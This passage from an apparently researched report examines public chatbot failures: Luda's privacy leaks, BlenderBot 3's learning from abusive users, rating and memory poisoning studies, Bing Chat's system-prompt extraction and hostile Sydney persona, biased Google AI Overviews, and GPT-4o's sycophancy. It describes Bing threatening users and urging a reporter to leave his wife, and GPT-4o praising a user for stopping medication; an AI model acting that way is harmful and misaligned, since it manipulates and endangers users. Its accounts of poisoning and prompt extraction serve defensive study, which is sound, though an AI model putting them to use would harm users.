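Kim said that Scatter Lab had fully expected such behaviour and that keywords could not block all of it. Critics blamed the persona itself, because it presented a young woman as cute and obedient. Kim answered that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda and denied that they had created it for sexual harassment, but this did not address whether the persona invited abuse regardless of their intent.

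The database may have made this worse. Cho and colleagues noticed that Luda often seemed to enjoy harassment and insults. Many of the stored sentences came from couples, who probably often answered sexual messages with affection and rarely had to rebuff a stranger. A model choosing the most fitting reply could therefore have given an abusive user a reply originally written to a partner.

Recognising abuse automatically is difficult too. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (*RICoTA*, 2025) gave 609 of the same conversations to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, and asked it to identify each user's purpose. Its answers matched the researchers' labels only 38% of the time. It was fairly good at spotting attempts to tame Luda, but it often mistook attempts to draw out hateful opinions for technical tests, and casual chat for some kind of test. Newer models would probably do better. The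 labels are also uncertain, because the researchers who assigned them agreed only moderately with one another.

### Names and addresses

The third problem was that Luda exposed personal details. Users said it had mentioned real names and detailed addresses. In some of the forum conversations, a user brought up an everyday subject, such as an address for a chicken delivery, and Luda replied with unrelated private information. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model might have reconstructed these details. The commission's findings point to a simpler explanation, that Luda matched questions about addresses with stored messages that contained addresses.

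Scatter Lab said in January 2021 that it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses from its data, but the commission found that the company had done nothing to delete or encrypt them in the messages used for training. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, adds that the company had not disguised people's identities in the reply database either. In August 2021 Kim still said that the company had been very strict about removing this information, and he disputed 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots. The commission's account is more credible because it had investigated the company and had no product to defend.

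Scatter Lab also leaked personal data separately from Luda's conversations. From October 2019 to January 2021, it shared 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside AI models on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The messages included 22 first names, 34 locations, people's genders, and whether they were friends or lovers. Most of that period was before Luda's launch, so withdrawing the chatbot could not have prevented the leak.

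### The privacy decision

On 28 April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for using personal data indiscriminately. The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used.

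The main dispute was over consent. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to those policies. The commission decided that users could not have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their private messages, let alone show them to strangers. It therefore found that the company had used the data for a purpose its users had not agreed to.

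Other violations had less to do with AI. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate permission and kept the data of users who had left. None of the eight violations concerned hateful replies. Getting proper consent for every message and removing every name would not necessarily have stopped the chatbot from insulting disabled people.

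The commission's chairman said the decision was controversial even among experts. Park, a lawyer, argued that it is extremely hard to find and remove all the personal information in ordinary writing, and that companies cannot easily tell how much the law requires them to remove. This is a reasonable concern for a company that tried to clean its data and missed a few names, but a weaker defence of Scatter Lab, which, according to the commission, had not cleaned its training data at all.

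### The users' lawsuit

Users also sued for damages. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people had applied to join the case, as Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the users' favour. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* explains that the court found the consent inadequate. It also rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that training Luda counted as scientific research, which does not require consent.

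The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290). Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), so these awards are not final. If all 600,000 people won even the smallest award, the company would owe 60 billion won, about 580 times the commission's fine. Private lawsuits could therefore deter companies much more than the fine, but only if many more people sue.

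### The 2022 relaunch

Three days after suspending Luda, Scatter Lab decided to discard its database and conversation model once the official investigations ended, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. By August it said it had erased the data used to develop Luda. It had also started asking Science of Love users for consent again, and three people now checked each piece of data for discriminatory content.

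The new version came out on 27 October 2022 on Scatter Lab's own platform. According to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the chatbot now used a generative model, Luda Gen1, to write each reply from scratch, and the system blocked sentences that people had written. Scatter Lab also disguised the identities in the training data, added software to detect abusive users, and introduced penalties for them.

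Blocking stored sentences stops the chatbot from repeating one person's private message word for word to someone else. But generative models can still leak training data and produce new insults, so the company also had to disguise identities, check the training data and detect abuse.

The only available evidence on whether this worked comes from Scatter Lab. The company checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. Lee's article doesn't give the sample size or define "safe", and there is no matching figure for the 2020 version. Even at that rate, a user who received 300 replies in a day would see one or two unsafe ones on average. In the three weeks of testing before the relaunch, weekly conversation per user was about 40% higher than with the previous model, but this measures how much people liked Luda, not its safety.

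A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary conversations, but much of the trouble in 2021 came from questions about particular groups. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the South Korean internet company Daum, called then for Luda to stay offline until it passed basic tests for discrimination and hate. That would mean running the garden shop's test with questions about lesbians, disabled people and other groups.

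## Meta's BlenderBot 3, 2022, and learning from users who may be abusive

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened a research chatbot to adults in the United States on a public website, partly to find out how a chatbot could learn from the public when some users were abusive. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a language model with 175 billion weights that could search the web and keep long-term notes about the user and its own persona. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on each reply and give a reason for disliking it. Meta planned to retrain the model on this feedback, put the new version online and repeat the process.

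### The first weekend

By Monday 8 August, BlenderBot 3 was in the news for repeating conspiracy theories. Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that it had told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president, and that it had lent support to the antisemitic myth that Jews control the economy. Hearing's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) described the same two problems. In other conversations the chatbot approved of Joe Biden or backed Bernie Sanders, so it seems to have had no consistent political views for anyone to corrupt.

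At least one such reply came unprompted, according to the reporter Jeff Horwitz, whose posts the AI Incident Database preserves. He wrote that the chatbot had opened a conversation by announcing that it had found a new conspiracy theory. Horwitz guessed that users had bombarded it with messages for and against Trump, but Meta planned to collect feedback first and retrain later, so the weights probably did not change that weekend. The conspiracy theories more likely came from the model's original training text, which included Reddit conversations, or from web pages it had retrieved. The website showed users which search results and notes had gone into a reply, so the people who received these replies could have checked whether a web page was the source. In either case, the fault was probably there at launch rather than the result of value drift.

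Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote that the offensive replies were painful to see but that researchers needed public demonstrations to build robust chatbots. Meta had warned from the start that the chatbot could be rude or offensive (Fortune, 2022). Users also had to promise not to provoke it deliberately. That promise shifts some blame onto those who broke it, but it did not protect users who received conspiracy theories without asking for them.

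Pineau also published figures from the first 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic, based on 260,000 messages and feedback from a quarter of participants. The 0.11% figure greatly understates the problem. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that paid judges reviewed a sample of messages from the demonstration's first three and a half months and found 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate. That was about 11 times the share that users had flagged over the same period. Most users rate few of the replies they read, so an unflagged reply may still be inappropriate.

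Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements, and it drew far less abuse than the public release. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues think press and social media coverage was part of the reason. The trial, like Scatter Lab's test of Luda on 2,000 people, was a poor guide to how the public would behave.

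### How to find dishonest ratings

If a user gives an antisemitic reply a thumbs up and the developer trains on that rating, the model becomes more likely to write such replies to everyone. This is a form of data poisoning, and its effect would last. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how to prevent it. In the paper's simplified version of the problem, users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Honest users are called "helpers" and dishonest ones "trolls", but the developer does not know which users are trolls.

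In one approach, the researchers judge each label separately. They split the data into several parts, set one aside, train a classifier on the rest, and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. After doing this for every part, they delete each example where the prediction and the user's label disagree, and train a final classifier on what remains. In a variant, they reverse the disputed labels instead of deleting the examples. Soft bootstrapping keeps every example but blends the user's label with the model's own prediction during training, so that implausible labels count for less.

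The other approach uses each user's record. The researchers make the same predictions, calculate the share that each user disagrees with, and delete everything from users whose share exceeds a threshold. They can also combine the approaches by removing the worst users first and then deleting disputed examples from everyone else.

A softer method, which Ju and colleagues call soft PURR, gives each example a trust score:

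score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the same user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability the classifier assigns to it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this trust counts in an example's score compared with the user's record. The researchers delete examples that score below a threshold.

### An example with 100 users

Suppose 100 users label ten messages each. Ninety helpers always label correctly and ten trolls always reverse the correct label, so the data contain 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. If a classifier used to check the labels is right about eight of each user's ten messages, its labels will differ from each helper's on two messages and from each troll's on eight.

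| Method | Correct labels left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 900 | 100 |
| Delete disputed examples | 720 | 20 |
| Reverse disputed labels | 800 | 200 |
| Delete users with more than five disputes | 900 | 0 |
| Delete those users, then disputed examples | 720 | 0 |
| Soft PURR | 900 | 0 |

Reversing disputed labels makes matters worse here, because it changes 180 correct labels from helpers. This example of soft PURR uses an α of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, with trust equal to 1 if the classifier agrees with a label and 0 if it does not. A helper's disputed label scores 0.7 × 8/9, or 0.62, and is kept, while a troll's undisputed label scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/9, or 0.38, and is removed.

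Patient abusers can escape all these methods. Suppose the classifier's two mistakes are always subtle insults that it labels safe. Ten patient abusers each label their eight easy messages honestly and mark only the two subtle insults as safe. Their labels always match the classifier's, so they have better records than the helpers. Deleting disputed examples would then remove the helpers' 180 correct labels for subtle insults and keep the abusers' 20 wrong ones, leaving the final classifier with only wrong labels for subtle insults.

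### What the methods achieved

Ju and colleagues tested the methods on messages that paid workers had written for an earlier study. The workers had deliberately made half of them hard to classify. In each trial the classifier learned from 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The researchers measured its errors on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

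The table gives results for trolls who reversed 80% of their labels and for "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe.

| Method | Error with no trolls | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Delete disputed examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Delete suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Delete suspect users, then disputed examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
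| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Delete troll examples with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing users entirely worked less well than in the example with 100 users, because these trolls gave correct labels a fifth of the time and the method discarded those too. The combined method did best against ordinary trolls even though only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples, so losing many honest labels did less harm in this test than keeping dishonest ones.

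No method worked against gaslight trolls. Soft bootstrapping did no better than keeping all the data, and the others did worse. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. They consider the attack realistic, since an abuser who wants a chatbot to accept veiled insults would behave this way.

The researchers also tried two of the methods on 527 messages people had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Soft PURR found troll-like messages more accurately than judging each message alone. These messages had no user ratings, so the test measured how well the methods could find bad behaviour, not whether they would catch a polite user who rated dishonestly. The study also did not examine repeated retraining, in which mistakes from one round could grow in the next.

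### BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 3 on its public conversations and called the result BlenderBot 3x. They first analysed 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. By this measure, about 60,000 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. They put the share of adversarial participants at about 30%.

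In the adversarial conversations, the paid judges found 23% of users' messages inappropriate but only 2.4% of the chatbot's. In the other conversations, they found 0.59% of its replies inappropriate. Because the other conversations contained far more replies, these rates imply that more than a third of the chatbot's inappropriate replies came from them.

Abusive users often rated replies honestly. The judges considered only 36% of the replies these users marked as off-topic to be good, compared with 77% of the replies these users left unrated. Their likes were less informative, since the judges considered 81% of the liked replies good, only slightly more than for unrated replies. A developer who deleted everything from these users would therefore lose some useful complaints.

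The researchers next trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will judge a reply good or bad. Trained on 94,428 ratings from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing suspect users with one of Ju and colleagues' methods raised its accuracy only to 82.0%. Training it instead on a smaller set of 22,928 labels from the paid judges raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

The reward model could then label the many replies that no user had rated. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3 to imitate the good replies. For the bad ones, they made each word less likely relative to a plausible alternative from the model's own predictions. They did this three times, and discarded examples labeled good if they came from users who had sent unsafe messages.

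Judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Members of the public also liked more of its replies and disliked fewer. The judges rated only replies in conversations that had been safe up to that point, so the comparison did not test how the model responded to abuse.

Experiments on a smaller version, with 3 billion weights, did test this. Training on the reward model's labels improved its conversation but not its safety. In the most abusive conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then taught it to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence that changed the subject. This raised the share to 99.4%, but the model also began to change the subject in harmless conversations. The researchers largely solved this by varying the sentence to suit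 the topic and treating needless changes of subject as bad replies. The scores may be too favourable, because they came from the team's own safety classifier, which had learned from the same demonstration.

That classifier also updated BlenderBot 3's output filter. On messages from the demonstration, it scored 98 out of 100, up from the old filter's 51, on a measure that combines how many unsafe messages a filter catches and how often it is right. The comparison disadvantages the old filter, because any unsafe reply that reached users was one it had missed. Even so, the gain shows how much a filter can miss if its designers train it without examples from the chatbot's own users.

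### False statements in BlenderBot 2's memory

Checking ratings does not stop users from influencing a chatbot through its memory. Atkins and colleagues planted false claims in the notes of the earlier BlenderBot 2 without needing to rate anything. The chatbot's summariser was trained on chats in which people described themselves, so it tended to store personal remarks and leave out general claims. It stored a note for only 5% of 7,178 true and false statements about COVID-19, but for 93% when the researchers attached an unrelated personal remark to each statement.

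To test whether BlenderBot 2 would repeat planted claims, the researchers followed each claim with 120 messages of small talk and then asked about the topic. When the chatbot relied on its memory alone, it gave the false claim in 59.4% of replies, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted the claim. When it could also search the web, the figures were 50.8% and 20.3%. Overall, planting a claim made the chatbot about 3.3 times as likely to repeat it. The paper reports this ratio as "328% more likely", but the increase was about 229%.

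These rates may be higher than a casual attempt would achieve, because the researchers sent each planted message five times. BlenderBot 2 read only five notes before it replied, so all five could be copies of one claim.

The wording of the later question also mattered. On one topic, the memory-only version produced the false claim 84% of the time when asked an open question, but only 4% of the time when asked directly whether the claim was true. A user who checked the chatbot with a direct question could therefore get a reassuring answer and still hear the false claim later.

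BlenderBot 3 resisted the original false claims, probably because its filter flagged their topics as sensitive. But Atkins and colleagues got it to remember and repeat a few unfamiliar ones. An attacker would need access to a victim's chatbot or to a memory that several people share.

### Learning from users since BlenderBot

Meta's project was unusually open, since it released the conversations and ratings for other researchers to study. BlenderBot 3 is now a historical system, but companies such as OpenAI and Cursor still learn from users. Cursor says it retrains its coding assistant every few hours because feedback on an older version is a less reliable guide to the current one and makes it easier to push a change too far. *BlenderBot 3x*, by contrast, had to learn mostly from replies that its predecessor had written months earlier.

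Some researchers want chatbots to learn continually. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on a fixed set of real conversations improved personalised replies, and predicts major gains if a public chatbot keeps updating itself from its users. Such a chatbot would need strong protection, because *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred malicious ratings could lastingly change a model's behaviour, even when mixed with many honest ones.

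Honest ratings can also mislead a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, found that people often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it once they get a full answer. A model that predicts these clicks therefore scores long answers above useful questions. People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so the clicks reward flattery. OpenAI had the same problem when it used ratings to train GPT-4o. After a failed experiment, the CharacterFlywheel developers stopped using predicted clicks as a direct reward signal and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

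## Microsoft's Bing Chat, 2023

On 7 February 2023, almost seven years after Tay, Microsoft released a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web before it replied. Microsoft (2023) first offered it as a limited preview and planned to open it to millions of people within weeks. By 17 February, the chatbot had threatened testers and told a reporter to leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited every conversation to five questions.

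There is no sign that users' messages retrained the model during those ten days. However, Microsoft released fixes daily, so two testers may have used slightly different versions of the system.

### A complaint from India

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to another robot. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Gupta then allegedly warned the chatbot that its behaviour might be reported, and it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was alone and powerless. Ben Schmidt, an information designer who drew attention to the complaint in February 2023, wrote that the Microsoft representative who handled it had no idea what was going on.

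Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine. But they closely resemble replies that testers published three months later, and if the date on the forum is right, Gupta cannot have copied those. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange, but it confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, and said that the tests had informed the new Bing.

### The first ten days

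Users soon got the new chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, did so by typing a request that the model followed instead of Microsoft's rule to keep the prompt secret. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, also obtained the prompt and posted it on Twitter. In the prompt, Microsoft named the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose that name.

When von Hagen later asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it called him a threat to its security and privacy, according to screenshots he published. Prakash (2023) cites a Washington Post report that the chatbot also claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" when a user questioning it turned out to be a journalist. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* reports that the chatbot declared another user an enemy after a series of questions. The programmer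 Simon Willison collected some of the strangest replies on a web page. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, Willison (2023) wrote on 24 February that more than a million people had visited the page.

Some arguments began when testers merely corrected the chatbot. It insisted that the year was 2022 and told testers who disagreed to change their attitude, according to Fortune (2023).

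The most famous conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript ran to about 10,000 words. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he withdrew his earlier recommendation of the new Bing. The column also ran in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), which gives the order of events.

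At first the chatbot introduced itself as Bing and politely declined to reveal its codename or instructions. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that hides dark desires, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that if it had one, it would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose asked more questions, it described fantasies about hacking and propaganda. After about an hour, it wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it loved Roose. For much of the second hour it insisted that Roose's marriage was unhappy, however often he denied this or tried to change the subject.

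### How one reply shapes the next

The model's weights presumably stayed the same throughout the evening, but by the end its context held two hours of conversation, including its own replies.

The chatbot's speech about its shadow self began as a hypothetical answer to a direct question from Roose. That answer put a character who resented its makers into the context, which made further replies in the character's voice more likely. Roose then asked for more of the same, and each answer gave the model more of the character to continue. The declarations of love built up in the same way. By the second hour the context contained many of them, and Roose's objections, though sincere, kept his marriage in the conversation.

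Near the end, Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love. The model could still do its ordinary job. The practical question made a practical answer the most likely reply for one turn, but the earlier conversation was still in the model's input.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why conversation length matters. Suppose each chatbot reply in a conversation has a 1% chance of being hostile until the first hostile reply, and a 50% chance after that. One conversation of 50 replies would contain between five and six hostile replies on average. Ten separate conversations of five replies each would contain about one in total. The model's weights and the total number of replies are the same in both cases, but in short conversations fewer replies follow a hostile one and can be influenced by it.

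Real conversations are less regular because users react. An insulted user may leave, or may argue and add more anger to the context. A columnist has a reason to continue if the exchange would make a good story. Researchers have since run controlled experiments to measure how far models drift in long conversations.

Microsoft's output filter did not stop the process. When the chatbot described making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, the filter appeared to delete the message after a moment and show an error notice. Outsiders do not know whether it also removed the message from the model's context. If it did not, the model would have kept processing a message that Roose could no longer see.

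This looks like a context-bound change, but Roose did not confirm it by clearing the conversation and starting again. He noted that he could have, but he wanted to see whether the chatbot would return to normal by itself. His earlier, shorter sessions partly substitute for that check, because in them the chatbot had behaved like what he called a cheerful but erratic reference librarian.

### Microsoft's account

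About a week after the launch, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful replies in an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users would not see it.

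The idea that the chatbot matched the user's tone explains its quarrels better than its romantic messages to Roose. He did not flirt with it, and he told it that he was happily married. If the model was matching a tone in the second hour, it was mostly the tone of its own earlier replies. Confusion about the question might explain an irrelevant answer, but it does not explain why the answers were hostile or amorous. A long conversation was not always necessary either, if correcting the chatbot about the year could start an argument.

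Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of their conversation might have contributed, and that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. Scott also said that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That is hard to accept, because Microsoft's staff could have talked to the chatbot for two hours about its feelings, and Gupta had described something similar on Microsoft's website before the launch.

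The same post reported that 71% of ratings on the new Bing's answers were favourable. As with BlenderBot 3, readers can infer little about rare failures from such a figure.

### A loop through the web

Bing's access to search created another feedback loop. Users posted the chatbot's replies online, journalists wrote about them, and the chatbot could then retrieve those pages when someone asked about Sydney or a person who had exposed it.

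Von Hagen's exchange is the clearest example. In his screenshots, he gave his name and asked what the chatbot thought of him, and its reply mentioned that he had published its rules. He had done so only days earlier, so the model almost certainly learned of it through search rather than in training.

The reason the reply was hostile is less certain. The model had instructions to keep its rules confidential and had apparently found pages showing that this user had published them, so an accusation was one plausible continuation. Some people also suppose that articles about an unhinged chatbot made Bing more unhinged. That could have happened, since a model can take up a character from a news story as easily as from a conversation. But showing it would require a record of what the chatbot retrieved before each reply and a comparison in which it could not see those pages. If Gupta's complaint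 is genuine, Sydney could be hostile before there was any such coverage to find.

Roose's conversation is weak evidence for this loop. The codename and the instructions were already online by then, but the chatbot could have taken the codename from its system prompt without searching.

Clearing the conversation does not break this kind of loop, because the next search can find the same pages. The loop can also affect a user who does nothing to provoke it but asks about a subject that leads the model to those pages. An operator can block the pages, tell the model how to treat reports about itself, or stop it from discussing the subject. A similar problem occurred in 2025, when Grok 4 went wrong after searching the web for its own surname.

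### Other explanations for Sydney

The two loops explain how a bad reply could lead to worse ones, but not why the model wrote the first bad reply. Provocation is only part of the answer. Roose admitted pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and he asked about its dark desires before it described any. But he had not asked it to say it loved him, and the testers who disputed the date wanted only a correct answer.

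Roose suggested that the model was drawing on science fiction novels in which a machine seduces a human. Its replies strongly resemble science fiction, where a captive machine that longs for freedom is a stock character, but nobody has traced a reply to a particular text. The idea also doesn't explain why Roose found Bing the strangest of the half a dozen advanced chatbots he had tested, since the others had presumably trained on similar books.

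The difference between Bing and other chatbots should therefore come from what Microsoft and OpenAI did after the first stage of training. They may have given the model too little preference training, the stage that turns people's judgements of replies into a reward signal. A model with little preference training tends to continue whatever kind of text it is given, and often repeats itself. This would fit the repetitive replies that Microsoft reported and the way the chatbot kept returning to the subject of love. The evidence is indirect, however, because Microsoft did not describe how the model was trained in its posts about the problem.

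The system prompt could also have contributed. It gave the model a second name and told it to keep that name secret, which could have suggested a story about a hidden self. In Roose's conversation, the chatbot presented the name as a secret just before it declared its love. But the same instructions were present in millions of uneventful conversations, so they cannot have been enough by themselves.

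These explanations can all be true. The model could have learned the character from fiction, got its name and its secret from the system prompt, and started playing it in response to Roose's messages, while thorough preference training might have prevented this. Gupta's exchange apparently involved an earlier model, which slightly favours causes that Microsoft carried over between versions, such as the persona or the training method. Microsoft could have tested these explanations by resending Roose's messages to copies of the system with a different prompt or more training, but it has not published such a test.

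### Five questions at a time

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Another post titled *The new Bing & Edge* explained that after five turns the context would be cleared and the user would have to start a new topic. According to the post, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began politely declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

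Within the week, Microsoft relaxed the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. By then it also planned to test a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative", according to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*. On 24 February the daily limit rose to 100, and ordinary searches stopped counting towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* records a later increase to 10 a session and 120 a day. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) gives the next limits as 15 a session and 150 a day, then 20 and 200 from 25 March.

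The last of these limits allowed conversations longer than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. Microsoft had either changed something else in the meantime, such as the model, the prompt or the filters, or decided to accept more risk. So a few weeks without trouble in late March would not show that the limits had worked.

An operator can impose a limit on conversation length within a day, without retraining anything, and it works whatever the subject. However, it does not prevent a hostile first reply, and it restricts well-meaning users as well as troublemakers. Someone revising a long document with Bing Chat had to start over after five questions and explain the task again. People who enjoyed talking to the chatbot lost most of what they had come for, only days after Microsoft had praised "social entertainment" as an unexpected new use. Bing Chat also refused to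 discuss Sydney, much as Zo had avoided politics, and this stopped harmless curiosity as well as baiting.

It is hard to say how many people minded Microsoft's cap on session length. Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that users had held more than 45 million chats after the first month, with an average of roughly three per session. But the cap was in place for most of that month, so the average cannot show how long people would have talked without it.

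### Google's AI Overviews, August 2026

A search-connected system can also fail on a single question, where limiting the length of conversations would not help. Google's AI Overviews are AI-generated answers that draw on online sources and appear above its search results. In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that they gave very different advice to people who wrote that they were alone with someone, depending on which group that person belonged to. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, tested this for the news site Futurism and published the results on 20 August. When the other person was African, the answer advised the user to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It gave a similar warning for an Indian person, but suggested making tea for a British person.

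Bhaskar Mitra, a researcher who studies search systems, got a harmful answer about being alone with a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, also notes that other people had reported such answers for other religions. The results probably varied with the place, the time and the user, and perhaps at random, so individual screenshots are a poor measure of how often each group drew a warning. There was at least one exception to the pattern, an answer about a Haitian which stated that nationality made no difference.

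Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and said that the inconsistent warnings were not unique to any one group, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. It also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Drecksler's *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). This explanation is supported by a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, which still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral. But a flag that reacted only to "alone" should have produced a warning about Britons too, so something else must have determined which searches got one, whether chance, the retrieved pages or associations in the model's weights.

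Some evidence suggests that the bias came from the model's weights. The French technology site Next put similar questions to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that all three chatbots answered more favourably about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and treated Roma people as dangerous. The common explanation is that models learn stereotypes that recur in their training text. That would account for the direction of the bias in Google's answers, but Next tested chatbots, so its results cannot establish what happened inside AI Overviews.

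Retrieved pages are the other possible cause. A month earlier, Google had blamed source websites when an AI Overview answered differently about wanting only a white doctor and wanting only a black one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Its reported statements in August did not repeat that explanation. The cause of the August answers is unknown beyond Google's remark about the safety flag. Nobody has published answers to the same searches from before August, so it is also unclear whether the answers involved any value drift or whether the fault had existed for months before anyone ran those searches.

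By 26 August, reporters who repeated the searches got neutral answers or requests for more context. The new answer about being alone with a Muslim mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews, so the system was apparently drawing on reports of its own behaviour, as Bing had. The fix may have been limited, because on 2 October Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), an article on a state-funded Russian news site, reported the same pattern in Russian. The advice ranged from spending a pleasant time together to assessing the threat and finding a crowded place, depending only on the other person's nationality.

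## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse harmful plans. Unlike Tay and Bing Chat, it was not hateful, but it belongs with them because the update changed what it praised and discouraged, and because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, partly on users' ratings, whereas Bing Chat's weights had apparently stayed the same while it quarrelled with testers. Flattery is harder to notice than abuse, since users have little reason to complain about praise.

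### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted screenshots of strange replies. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey, and ChatGPT answered "I am so proud of you" (CNN, 2025). Another claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals, and ChatGPT praised them for prioritising what mattered most to them. It also praised somebody for getting angry at a person who had asked for directions (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

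OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, but it acknowledged the general pattern in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May.

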